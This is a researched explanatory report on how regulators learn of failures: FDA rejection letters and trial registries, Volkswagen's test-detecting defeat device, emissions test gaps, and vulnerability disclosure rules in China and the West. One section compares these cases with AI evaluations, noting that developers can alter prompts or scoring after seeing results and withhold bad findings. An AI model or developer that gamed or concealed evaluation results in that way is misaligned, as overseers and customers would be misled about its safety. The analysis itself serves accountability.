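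The FDA's policy of publishing complete response letters has been unstable. In April 2026 a law firm petitioned the agency for an unnamed drug company, asking it to involve companies more and redact the letters more fully. The FDA stopped publishing that month. Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the policy, left in May after asking Congress to give the agency explicit authority to release the letters. The FDA confirmed the pause only in July, and days later it posted 14 new letters, Fierce Biotech reported. By 12 November it appeared to have stopped again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

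Staff time, as well as trade secrets, has been an obstacle to publishing the FDA's complete response letters. Scott Gottlieb, an earlier commissioner, favoured publication but then decided against it, citing the work of blacking out confidential passages, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. The European Medicines Agency makes applicants justify the redactions they want, keeps the final decision, and usually publishes some account of a refusal or withdrawal, according to Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*. A regulatory consultant told BioSpace that companies and the FDA would both write differently once they knew that the public would read the letters.

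### Registering a trial before anyone knows the result

A rejection letter comes at the end of the process and covers only drugs that reach the FDA. A public register helps with missing results earlier because it shows that a trial exists before anyone knows its results, which is what Milgrom's skeptical regulator needs to know. A register also records the planned primary outcome, so readers can check whether the published article reports the same one.

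The US government opened such a register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies and universities were slow to use it. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that had been registered in advance. Turner and colleagues report that registrations rose by 73% in five months the following year. In 2007 Congress required many trials to be registered and their basic results to be posted. Organisers generally have to post these results within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome, but they can delay if the product is not yet on the market. Detailed rules took effect in 2017.

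DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked how well this worked in a 2020 paper in the *Lancet*. Of 4,209 trials with results due, 41% had met the one-year deadline and 64% had posted results at all. Companies' odds of complying were about three times those of universities and other non-commercial organisers, so much of the non-reporting had no obvious commercial motive. Many universities had no policy on reporting results. In a 2018 survey, only 35% of academic organisations had one, according to *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*.

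More recent figures show little sign of progress. *The global landscape of pediatric monoclonal antibody (mAb) clinical trials* (2026) cites an estimate that about 60% of the trials covered by the law miss the deadline and that fewer than half of industry trials comply fully. The 60% figure is so close to DeVito's that it may well rest on data of the same age. In the paper's own sample of 1,863 trials of antibody drugs in children, 572 had posted results, but US law did not require all 1,863 to do so.

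The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. By the time of the 2022 antidepressant study, potential fines had passed $5 billion, and the government had collected none of them. The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. In most of the models of disclosure, concealment is hard to detect. Here anyone could see online which results were overdue, and the authorities still did not punish the organisers. A penalty for concealment does not deter companies and universities if they expect never to pay it.

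### Sinovac's vaccine in Brazil

Governments can also have a stake in a trial. In 2020 the Butantan Institute, a research centre owned by the Brazilian state of São Paulo, tested the Chinese company Sinovac's Covid-19 vaccine on health workers. Butantan also planned to manufacture the vaccine. São Paulo's governor, João Doria, promoted it heavily, while his rival, President Jair Bolsonaro, disparaged it as Chinese.

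On 23 December 2020 Butantan said that the vaccine had passed the 50% efficacy that regulators required, but it withheld the exact figure because Sinovac wanted to reconcile the data with trials in other countries. It announced 78% on 7 January 2021 and 50.4% five days later.

Both numbers came from the same trial. The lower one was based on all confirmed cases with symptoms: 85 among the vaccinated and 167 in a placebo group of almost equal size. The higher one was based only on people who needed medical care, seven against 31. Butantan had also announced complete protection against moderate and severe disease. That claim rested on seven cases, all in the placebo group, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

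The sequence of announcements is documented, and critics alleged that Butantan had led with the better number to mislead the public. Its scientists replied that they had counted very mild cases that a less strict trial would have ignored. That is a reasonable defence of the vaccine, but it doesn't explain the order of the announcements. The protocol's primary outcome covered all symptomatic cases, so Butantan had led with a secondary outcome, much as the antidepressant articles did. The dispute was about which cases to count, and the critics did not show that anyone had falsified data. Brazil's regulator authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 17 January.

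In November 2020 the regulator suspended the same trial over the death of a participant, which the organisers said had nothing to do with the vaccine. President Bolsonaro called the suspension a victory for himself. The trial resumed two days later.

### Trials run only in China

Both sides in the dispute over the lung cancer drug sintilimab accepted the reported result but disagreed about whether it was relevant to US patients. The Chinese company Innovent developed the drug, and its US partner, Eli Lilly, applied for approval based on a trial of 397 patients, all in China. In that trial, adding sintilimab to chemotherapy delayed the cancer's growth.

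On 10 February 2022 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should first run another trial relevant to US patients. The agency objected that patients in the existing trial did not reflect the diversity of the US population. It also objected that the comparison group had received chemotherapy alone, although US patients by then usually received a similar drug alongside it. The trial's main measure was the time until the cancer grew, but the FDA wanted to know whether patients lived longer. In March the FDA rejected the application, and Lilly stated plainly in its announcement that the agency had recommended a new trial in several countries.

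These reasons are on record, but there was also an allegation that politics or the interests of US drug makers played a part. It had some basis, because the FDA's head of cancer drugs, Richard Pazdur, had sounded open to Chinese data in 2019 and Lilly had promised to charge less than its competitors. But the weak comparison group would have been a problem wherever the trial took place, and the FDA approved another Chinese cancer drug, toripalimab, in October 2023 based on trials run in Asia. However, toripalimab treats a cancer of the upper throat that is rare in the United States and had no approved treatment there, so the need was greater and a US trial would have been harder to run.

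Draft FDA guidance from 2024 asks companies that test cancer drugs in several countries to include enough US patients, whichever the other countries are. In September 2025, the *New York Times* reported on a draft executive order that would single out trial data from China for closer scrutiny and higher fees. A rule for one country's data might still have a scientific basis, but it would be harder to tell apart from a trade measure than a rule that treats every seller alike.

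Published rejection letters help outsiders judge such cases. In July 2026 the FDA rejected a cancer treatment from the Chinese company Hengrui and its partner Elevar for the third time, and it posted the letter the same day Hengrui announced the decision, Fierce Biotech reported. A published letter puts officials' reasons on record for other scientists to examine, though it can't prove that the officials had no other motive.

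### How far the comparison with AI holds

The FDA knew about the failed antidepressant trials for years while doctors read that almost every trial had succeeded. AI developers have the same opportunity as the antidepressant makers to tell a government one thing and their customers another. Even if developers gave government testers every result, customers would learn only what the developer or the government chose to publish.

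Much of the rest does not apply to AI, because drug regulation depends on a fixed protocol and a regulator with the full data. AI developers do not generally file a binding plan with a regulator before each evaluation. They can change the prompts, the number of attempts or the scoring after seeing the first results, often for good reasons. No regulator has a complete file to compare with the published system card, so Turner's method would not work for AI models today. Researchers can find individual omissions, but they can't calculate what share of bad results developers leave out.

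The drug rules would be difficult to copy exactly for AI tests. A pill stays the same after its trial, but a developer may keep training a model after testing it. Psychiatrists have used the same depression scales for decades, while an AI test may be too easy for newer models within a year. A protocol would need to cover one version of one model, and the developer would need some way to amend it openly. AI tests are also easier to keep secret. A drug trial involves hundreds of patients, hospitals and ethics committees, so many people outside the company know about it, whereas a few employees can run an AI evaluation in days on the company's own computers. A public register of AI evaluations would therefore miss some tests unless someone could inspect the developer's internal records.

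## How did carmakers cheat emissions tests, and why did regulators miss it?

The drug companies reported their failed trials to the FDA but misled doctors and investors, whereas Volkswagen misled regulators. It sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that made them run cleaner during the official emissions test than on the road. Regulators in the United States and Europe approved the cars for years, although their tests were compulsory and the measurements accurate.

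### A test that a car can recognise

Governments limit cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs. To treat every maker alike, they give every car the same test. The car stands in a laboratory with its driven wheels on rollers, and a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The schedule Europe used until 2017 took just under 20 minutes and covered about 11 kilometres.

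These conditions are easy for software to recognise. On rollers, for example, the wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote in a formal notice to Volkswagen that the company's software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If the readings matched a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. US law prohibits such software, which it calls a "defeat device".

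Volkswagen had a commercial reason to cheat. Cleaning NOx from diesel exhaust uses extra fuel or a fluid that someone has to refill, and the equipment can wear out. According to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, the scheme began after its engineers realised that they could not design a diesel that met the new US limits and still attracted enough American buyers.

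### How a $69,000 study exposed Volkswagen

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), an environmental research group, was not looking for cheats. It knew that diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and that the difference was larger in Europe. It wanted to learn how carmakers met the stricter US rules so that European buyers could have the same improvements, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek article, Magzter's *How Could Volkswagen's Top Engineers Not Have Known?*

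The ICCT hired a laboratory at West Virginia University to test the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. The laboratory received about $69,000 and tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, according to its slides (CAFEE, 2019). The team put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on set routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*.

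WVU Today (2015) reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the US standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit. This showed that a diesel could meet the US standard on the road, so neither the test method nor the routes could explain the Volkswagen results.

When California's air regulator and the EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation, the company blamed "various technical issues and unexpected in-use conditions" for more than a year, in the words of the EPA's notice. In December 2014 it recalled nearly 500,000 US cars for a software update that was supposed to fix the problem. According to the statement of facts, Volkswagen employees also used a software update to make the cars better at recognising a test, and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement. California tested the repaired cars in 2015 and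 found that they still polluted far too much.

The two agencies then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained the results. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to using a defeat device. By then it had little to gain from further denial, because it was already losing the sales that the lie had protected. Regulators got the confession by threatening the same market access that Volkswagen had cheated to keep.

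### What it cost

The EPA's first notice covered 482,000 US cars. In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to a settlement of up to $14.7 billion, mainly to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners. Its guilty plea in 2017 added a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. One charge was obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents, and that part of the case resembles a penalty for concealment. Volkswagen has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, mostly in the United States, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

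US courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017, one of them for seven years. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and gave two of them prison terms.

These sums did not deter Volkswagen, probably because its managers thought discovery unlikely. The first of the cars were 2009 models, and no regulator caught them in the next five years. US officials had caught seven truck-engine makers in 1998 with software that weakened emissions controls on the highway. They already used portable equipment to test heavy trucks, but they did not routinely use it on cars.

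European officials had even more warning. In 2011, the European Commission's own scientists published road measurements that showed diesel cars emitting far more NOx than the limit allowed. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that the Commission and national authorities had known about the discrepancy for years and had not searched for defeat devices. Officials had mostly attributed it to an outdated test. This was partly true, which made the cheating easier to overlook.

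### One approval for the whole European market

A carmaker in Europe needed approval from only one national authority, which it could choose, and every other EU country then had to accept that approval. The carmaker also paid for the testing, so a strict authority or laboratory risked losing business to a more lenient one. Another country that later found a problem could complain, but in general only the authority that had issued the approval could withdraw it.

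The largest carmaking countries were responsible for policing their own manufacturers. For example, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) had approved many of the Volkswagen diesels. Ministers were responsible for clean air but also wanted to protect jobs. In a foreword to the UK Government's report on its diesel tests, a transport minister told carmakers to cut emissions rapidly and praised Britain's "great car industry" in the same paragraph.

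In December 2016 the European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany, Britain and several other countries, in part for failing to penalise Volkswagen. EU rules that took effect in 2020 let the Commission test cars itself, order recalls and fine carmakers up to €30,000 per car, though national authorities still grant approvals.

### Germany against Italy

After the Volkswagen scandal, the KBA tested other makers' diesels. In 2016 it reported that a Fiat engine switched off its emissions controls after 22 minutes, about two minutes after the official test would have ended, according to Gardner Web's *Germany Wants EC to Mediate Dispute Over Fiat Diesel Emissions*. Fiat Chrysler denied using a defeat device. Tromans (2016) reported in *Fiat Chrysler denies accusations of emissions cheat device* that Italy had approved the cars and that its authorities backed the company.

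Germany could not withdraw an Italian approval, so it asked the Commission to step in. In January 2017, Germany called for a recall. Italy's transport minister, Graziano Delrio, replied that nobody gives orders to a sovereign nation (Fortune, 2017). He also made the legal argument that Italy's authority had judged Fiat's device just as Germany's had judged Volkswagen's (Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport, *Delrio, FCA emissions case*, 2017). He suggested that Germany was acting for election reasons.

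Both governments had an interest in the result. Germany could make Volkswagen's conduct look less exceptional by finding another cheat, and Fiat was one of Italy's largest employers. But the KBA's claim was specific enough that anyone with the car and the equipment could check it. A timer that runs slightly longer than the test is also hard to explain as engine protection, the main exception European law allows.

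Italy's response was weaker. Its investigation of 18 cars found no illegal devices, but the ministry had at first let Fiat Chrysler skip some of the tests, according to Autovista24's *FCA cleared as Italian diesel probe finds no defeat devices*. By the time the final report included those tests, Italy was defending the company against Germany.

The Commission's mediation ended with a "common understanding" that Fiat should reduce the car's emissions. That may have got the cars repaired, but it left the public without a clear answer about who had been right. EUobserver's *Much remains unclear after German-Italian spat on Fiat* could not establish whether Germany still stood by its accusation or whether Italy had conceded. In May 2017 the Commission opened a case against Italy because it was not convinced that Fiat Chrysler had shown a technical need for the device, according to ANSA's *EC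 opens FCA infringement procedure* (2017).

Courts still disagree about what counts as a defeat device. In July 2026 the High Court in London examined 20 sample vehicles and rejected most of the claims against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. The judge limited the term to devices meant to sense the test cycle and change how the emissions controls work, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). The ruling also applies to about 800,000 similar claims against other makers. Lawyers for the car owners said that courts elsewhere in Europe had read the law much more broadly and that they were considering an appeal. The court scheduled another trial for October 2026 to decide the consequences of any breaches and whether owners should receive damages.

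Under the narrow definition, a car can pollute much more in conditions such as cold weather without having a defeat device, as long as its software was not designed around the test. This distinction does not help the driver or the people who breathe the exhaust.

### The gap that needed no cheating

Official figures for carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, which depend directly on how much fuel a car burns, also fell further below real-world emissions, mostly for reasons other than illegal software. Carmakers could use the old test's generous tolerances, such as starting with a fully charged battery, and design their cars to do well on its gentle driving schedule. Much of this tuning to the test was legal.

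The ICCT has tracked the difference for more than a decade. Its latest report, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), combines drivers' own fuel records with data from monitors in about 8 million cars. The EU has required these monitors in all new combustion and hybrid cars since 2021. The table shows how far average CO2 emissions on the road exceeded the official figure.

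| Year of registration | Official test | Petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 4% | – |
| 2016 | Old | about 37% | – |
| 2018 | New | about 8% | – |
| 2021 | New | 18% | 265% |
| 2023 | New | 19% | 401% |

The jump from 8% to 18% exaggerates the change because the figures up to 2018 come from drivers' records and the later ones from the monitors. Drivers' records for 2021 to 2023, which include few company cars, show a gap of only 11% to 12%. An earlier ICCT report put the gap under the old test as high as 42%, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*. Both sources agree that the new test, introduced from 2017, is more realistic than the old one and that the gap has been growing again since.

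Between 2018 and 2023, the average official emissions of new cars fell by 28%, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15%. Nearly all of the real improvement came from electric cars. Without them, the official figure fell by 16% and the real one by 1%.

Since 2017, the EU has required a road test for NOx using portable equipment. Car software has more trouble recognising a road test than a laboratory one because the route, traffic and weather vary. The road limit was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit, but diesels approved under this rule emit far less NOx on the road than those sold at the time of the scandal.

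Plug-in hybrids have the largest gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions because owners charge them less often than regulators assumed. These cars can run on a battery or on fuel, so their official figure depends on the utility factor, the share of distance that regulators assume drivers cover on electricity. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026) gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre on petrol. Its official figure is 40 grams per kilometre if regulators assume it covers 75% of its distance on electricity, and 120 if they assume 25%.

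The newest data cover cars registered in 2024. Transport & Environment (T&E) calculated from them that plug-in hybrids emit 145 grams per kilometre on the road, which is six times the official figure of 24 and only 14% less than conventional cars (*Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*). T&E campaigns for electric cars, but its figures come from official data on 220,000 vehicles and continue the trend that the ICCT found.

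A generous guess at the utility factor can save a carmaker from a fine or from having to sell more electric cars. A carmaker whose new cars exceed its average CO2 target pays €95 per gram over the target for every new car it registered that year. One that sells a million cars and misses by five grams owes €475 million.

The EU planned to make the utility factor more realistic on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing the change until 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. It argued that the delay would give carmakers time to invest in better cars and encourage longer electric ranges. Germany's car industry association welcomed the proposal, and Volkswagen had been asking for more flexible targets as Chinese competitors gained ground, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*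 (2026). Member states are due to vote on the proposal on 8 December.

In this case, the monitors work, the EU publishes the data, and no carmaker is hiding anything. The official figure is still wrong because correcting it would cost manufacturers money. Better measurement ended the secrecy but not the commercial pressure, which now falls on the people who write the rules.

### Was US enforcement protectionist?

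Some Germans suspected that the United States was using its courts to help its own industry. In October 2016 Peter Ramsauer, a former German transport minister who then chaired the parliament's economics committee, accused the US of a kind of economic war. He cited the penalty US officials were seeking from Deutsche Bank, but the same complaint could be made about Volkswagen.

There is some evidence for it. Only about one in twenty of the affected cars was in the United States, yet most of the money Volkswagen paid went there. European carmakers specialised in diesel cars, which American carmakers hardly sold at home, so strict NOx rules cost American carmakers little. The day before the EPA accused Volkswagen, General Motors settled a criminal case over a faulty ignition switch linked to 124 deaths. It paid $900 million, about a third of Volkswagen's later criminal penalty.

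But the ICCT began the investigation hoping to help European diesel buyers, not to attack German industry, and its study included a BMW that did well. Volkswagen also lied to regulators for more than a year, which would have raised the penalty for a carmaker from any country. Much of what Volkswagen paid in the United States went to its own customers, who had stronger legal claims than its customers in Europe.

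US regulators also pursued other makers. The seven truck-engine companies they caught in 1998 included Caterpillar and Cummins, both American. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler, the Italian-American group that made Jeeps and Ram trucks, of manipulating emissions tests. The company agreed to settlements worth about $800 million in 2019, and its US subsidiary later pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. In a settlement announced in full in January 2024, Cummins agreed to pay a $1.675 billion penalty over engines in Ram trucks. That was the largest civil penalty under the Clean Air Act, exceeding Volkswagen's.

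The West Virginia laboratory also tested Fiat Chrysler's diesels. The company responded that a law firm suing it seemed to have commissioned the work, Automotive Testing Technology International reported. It also questioned whether road results could fairly be compared with results from the EPA's laboratory procedures. The source of the funding does not determine whether the measurements were right, but the objection about comparing road and laboratory results deserved an answer.

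Protectionism is therefore a poor explanation for why the US prosecuted Volkswagen. It is harder to rule out that protectionism affected the size of the penalties, because these cases all differed in the number of cars, the harm and the amount of lying.

### Who else pays for a bad finding

Volkswagen's German competitors also lost US sales. *Firms and Collective Reputation*, by Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, treats the scandal as a natural experiment, comparing how sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart changed after September 2015 with how sales of other makes changed. It also uses a model of car buyers' preferences to separate three effects: some buyers trusted German cars less, some gave up on diesel, and some who would have bought a Volkswagen chose another German brand.

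The loss of trust was the largest effect. The 2019 version of the study estimates that the three brands sold about 105,000 fewer cars, worth $5.2 billion, after accounting for the customers they gained from Volkswagen. In the published version, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimate that buyers valued the other German cars $2,057 less on average and that the damage to reputation cut the brands' annual US sales by 34.6%. These estimates are relative to what would have happened without the scandal, and they assume that German and other makes would otherwise have followed similar trends. The difference between the two versions is another reason for caution about the exact size of the effect. BMW lost sales even though its car had done well in the emissions study that exposed Volkswagen.

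A bad finding about one company can therefore be expensive for its country's whole industry. This gives a government a reason to defend a domestic company even without the special attachment that Italy may have had to Fiat. It also gives foreign competitors more to gain from publicity, because they can take sales from the whole industry and not just from the guilty company. Competitors from the same country may win some of the guilty company's customers, but they would do better if nobody found out, unless they can prove that their own products are different.

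AI companies could face the same problem if buyers judge models by their country of origin. A safety failure in one Chinese model might then reduce sales of other Chinese models, and the same would be true of American models abroad. A developer with good results would have a reason to let outsiders repeat its tests before a domestic competitor's failure hurt them both.

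## What happens when governments treat software flaws as strategic assets?

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen could publish their road measurements without increasing any car's emissions. But publishing a software flaw before the maker has repaired it can do harm, because criminals and spies can use the description to attack anyone who runs the software. Honest reporting therefore depends on who learns of the flaw first. Governments also care who learns first, because their own hackers need flaws that nobody has repaired.

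### Telling the maker first

Security researchers have developed a routine for reporting software flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker writes a repair (a patch), and the public learns the details once the patch is out or an agreed deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' software, normally allows 90 days. Makers have commercial reasons to ignore a flaw, but the deadline makes that harder because the flaw will soon be public.

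The routine works only if the people who find flaws don't expect to be punished. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often has to break into a system as an attacker would, and some companies have responded with legal threats. Many others now promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules, and pay for good reports.

Reporting a flaw also fails if someone diverts the report from the software's maker. A flaw that the maker doesn't know about, called a zero-day, is valuable to an intelligence agency until customers install a patch. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly kept a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and told Microsoft only after someone stole the attack tool built on it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used the flaw and disrupted British hospitals, although a patch had been available for two months.

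*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) examines China, which made it compulsory to report software flaws to the government. The paper points out that companies and private researchers in the United States report the flaws they find voluntarily. The US government decides case by case whether to tell software makers about the flaws it holds.

### China's 48-hour rule

Three Chinese agencies issued the rules in July 2021, effective that September. A company doing business in China must report flaws in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they arrange it with the maker and the ministry. They also may not publish code that demonstrates an attack or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Makers that fail to repair or report a flaw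 risk fines of up to 500,000 yuan, according to the law firm Garrigues. Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) still lists the 48-hour deadline.

A Chinese researcher can therefore still warn a foreign maker. But if that maker does business in China, it then has 48 hours to report the flaw to the ministry, so the ministry will usually hear of it before a patch is ready. The ministry passes reports to the police ministry and the national computer emergency centre. Cary and Del Rosso found that organisations with access to the centre's database included a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, which runs much of China's spying, and a known military contractor.

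Insurance Journal (2025) reported that China's foreign ministry has defended the rules as a way to prevent leaks. This is a legitimate aim, and Cary and Del Rosso accept that the government's database probably helps Chinese security companies detect attacks. They doubt that it speeds up repairs much, because makers usually patch quickly anyway.

The best-known test of the rules came within three months, when an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported a flaw in Log4j on 24 November 2021. Log4j is a free component that a vast number of programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server just by getting it to record a particular line of text. The engineer told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, as coordinated disclosure requires.

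Alibaba told the Chinese government only after the flaw had become public, 17 days past the two-day deadline, according to Risky Business' *Srsly Risky Biz*, which summarised an investigation by the US Cyber Safety Review Board. On 22 December 2021, Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* cited state-backed media reports that regulators had suspended an information-sharing partnership with the company. The suspension was for six months, according to the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP. The US board praised Alibaba's conduct but could not confirm the punishment. Robert Silvers, the board's chair, told reporters that Alibaba "did the right thing" and had probably suffered for it, according to CyberScoop.

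Losing a partnership for six months is a mild penalty for a company of Alibaba's size. It is also unclear whether Alibaba broke a binding rule, since Log4j was somebody else's product. SCMP wrote that the law "encourages" companies to tell the government first, whereas Cary and Del Rosso read it as covering products that a company only uses. This uncertainty probably makes the penalty a more effective warning, because an engineer who can't tell whether the rule applies is safest reporting flaws to the ministry at once, or not looking for them in other people's software.

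### What changed after 2021

The clearest measured change is a drop in new entries in a public Chinese database of flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. The national emergency centre published a few hundred such flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Its total for all kinds of software also fell significantly.

The cause of the missing entries is harder to establish. Some may be late because the rules forbid publication before a patch. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the ministry is not passing the reports on to makers of industrial systems. If it were, they argue, the makers would release patches and the entries would then appear. One foreign company told them that it was submitting its own flaws to the ministry, received no reports from it in return, and was getting far fewer reports from China than before. That fits their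 explanation, but it is one company's experience, and Chinese researchers may also have stopped looking for such flaws or kept quiet about them.

American policy had already reduced reports of software flaws from China. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the Atlantic Council's earlier report *Dragon Tails* found that some Chinese companies disclosed far fewer flaws after the United States put them on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. A fall in reports from China after 2021 therefore can't be attributed entirely to the Chinese rules.

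Cary and Del Rosso calculate that 151 Chinese security companies give the Ministry of State Security at least 1,955 software flaws a year, 141 of them critical. They derived these minimums from the ministry's membership requirements, not from a count of actual submissions. The companies also supply a separate database that existed before the 2021 rules.

The evidence that Chinese hackers use the reported flaws is mostly indirect. Microsoft found in 2022 that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days and called the new rules a likely reason. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this as a sign that fears of stockpiling had come true, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress,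 states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Insurance Journal reported more specific evidence from leaked chats, in which employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. But those flaws came from the contest, not from the reports that companies must file.

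Since 2008, Microsoft had given selected security companies early details of software flaws so they could prepare protections before the patches came out. In July 2025, Chinese state hackers began attacking its SharePoint server software at about the time Microsoft was sending out those details, and the company looked into a possible leak. It did not wait for proof before limiting what it shared. Bloomberg reported in August that Microsoft had stopped giving demonstration code to participants in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. These participants now get a general description when the patch comes out.

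Microsoft published no evidence that a participant had leaked anything, but its policy makes sense because a company may be unable to both obey a 48-hour reporting law and keep Microsoft's secrets. The downside is that customers of Chinese security firms have to wait longer for protection.

### How an export control caught the defenders

Western governments have also obstructed disclosure, in one case by accident. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses. In December 2013 its 41 members added controls related to "intrusion software", after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

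The definition covered software that defeats a computer's protections to take data or run an outsider's instructions. Members agreed to control the systems that generate and deliver such software, and the technology for developing it. But a researcher may have to explain the same technology to show a software maker how an attacker could break in. The definition depended on what the software did, regardless of why someone was sharing it.

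The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015. Google objected that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences, because its security staff discuss flaws across many borders. That autumn HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan, where the controls already applied, and the organiser blamed the legal complications. The department received more than 200 comments, most of them critical, and dropped the proposal.

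American officials then reopened the negotiations, with security researchers on their delegation. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. Defenders had waited four years for this exemption, even with large companies arguing for them. The United States' own revised rule took effect in 2022. It broadly exempted security work but still limited dealings with some foreign governments, including China's and Russia's.

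### Three reviews of foreign technology

Governments also look for flaws in foreign products to decide whether to buy them. The most published evidence comes from Britain's review of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. From 2010, a centre in Banbury examined the code of Huawei equipment used in British networks. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the staff had British security clearance. From 2014, a board led by a senior British cybersecurity official supervised the centre and published annual reports.

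The 2019 report described poor engineering. The software for one mobile base station, for example, contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption component. The older versions had known flaws, and engineers repairing a flaw in OpenSSL have to find and replace every copy. The board could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risk. The report also said that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

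These findings did not lead directly to the ban. Britain already knew about the defects in January 2020, when it allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. Its reasons for the limit included the defects and the Chinese state's power over the company. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that they could no longer be confident in the equipment once Huawei had to replace those chips. In July the British government banned new purchases from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027. The official reason was the US sanctions, though American pressure on Britain may also have mattered.

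China's review of the American memory maker Micron is almost the opposite case. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It did not name a flaw or describe a test. Micron's finance chief said that the company did not know what the concerns were and that no customer had complained about security.

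The ruling excluded Micron from part of the market. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the company would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered. Outsiders can't tell whether the ruling was based on a technical finding. The United States had imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China seven months before the ruling, and Chinese buyers could get memory from Korean and domestic suppliers, so China could retaliate against Micron without much harm to itself.

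On 31 July 2025 the same regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for China to comply with US export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into or control a device. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for chips that report their location, and claims by unnamed American experts that Nvidia could already track chips and shut them down remotely. It published no examination of an H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches.

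Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, according to press reports. The regulator had published only a suspicion, so no public finding could have justified this. The suspicion had some basis, because members of Congress had introduced a bill to require location checks. The Chinese government also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and the public evidence does not show which motive mattered more.

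### What a vendor learns from Huawei

Huawei gave British examiners more access to its code than its rivals did, and newspapers around the world then reported its defects. Ericsson and Nokia, its main competitors, never went through a comparable public review, so readers could learn how many copies of OpenSSL were in a Huawei base station but not how many were in an Ericsson or Nokia one. This made Huawei look worse than its competitors, though nobody had shown that it was. Huawei eventually lost the market, and better code would not have prevented that.

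Huawei benefited from letting examiners inspect its code, which a vendor would overlook if it concluded that keeping its code closed is safer. The arrangement helped Huawei sell equipment in Britain for about ten years, while the United States kept the company out of its largest networks. Huawei also got an official statement from the examiners that the defects did not look like sabotage, which its own denials could not replace. Micron and Nvidia had no such independent record to point to, though one probably would not have changed the Chinese regulator's mind.

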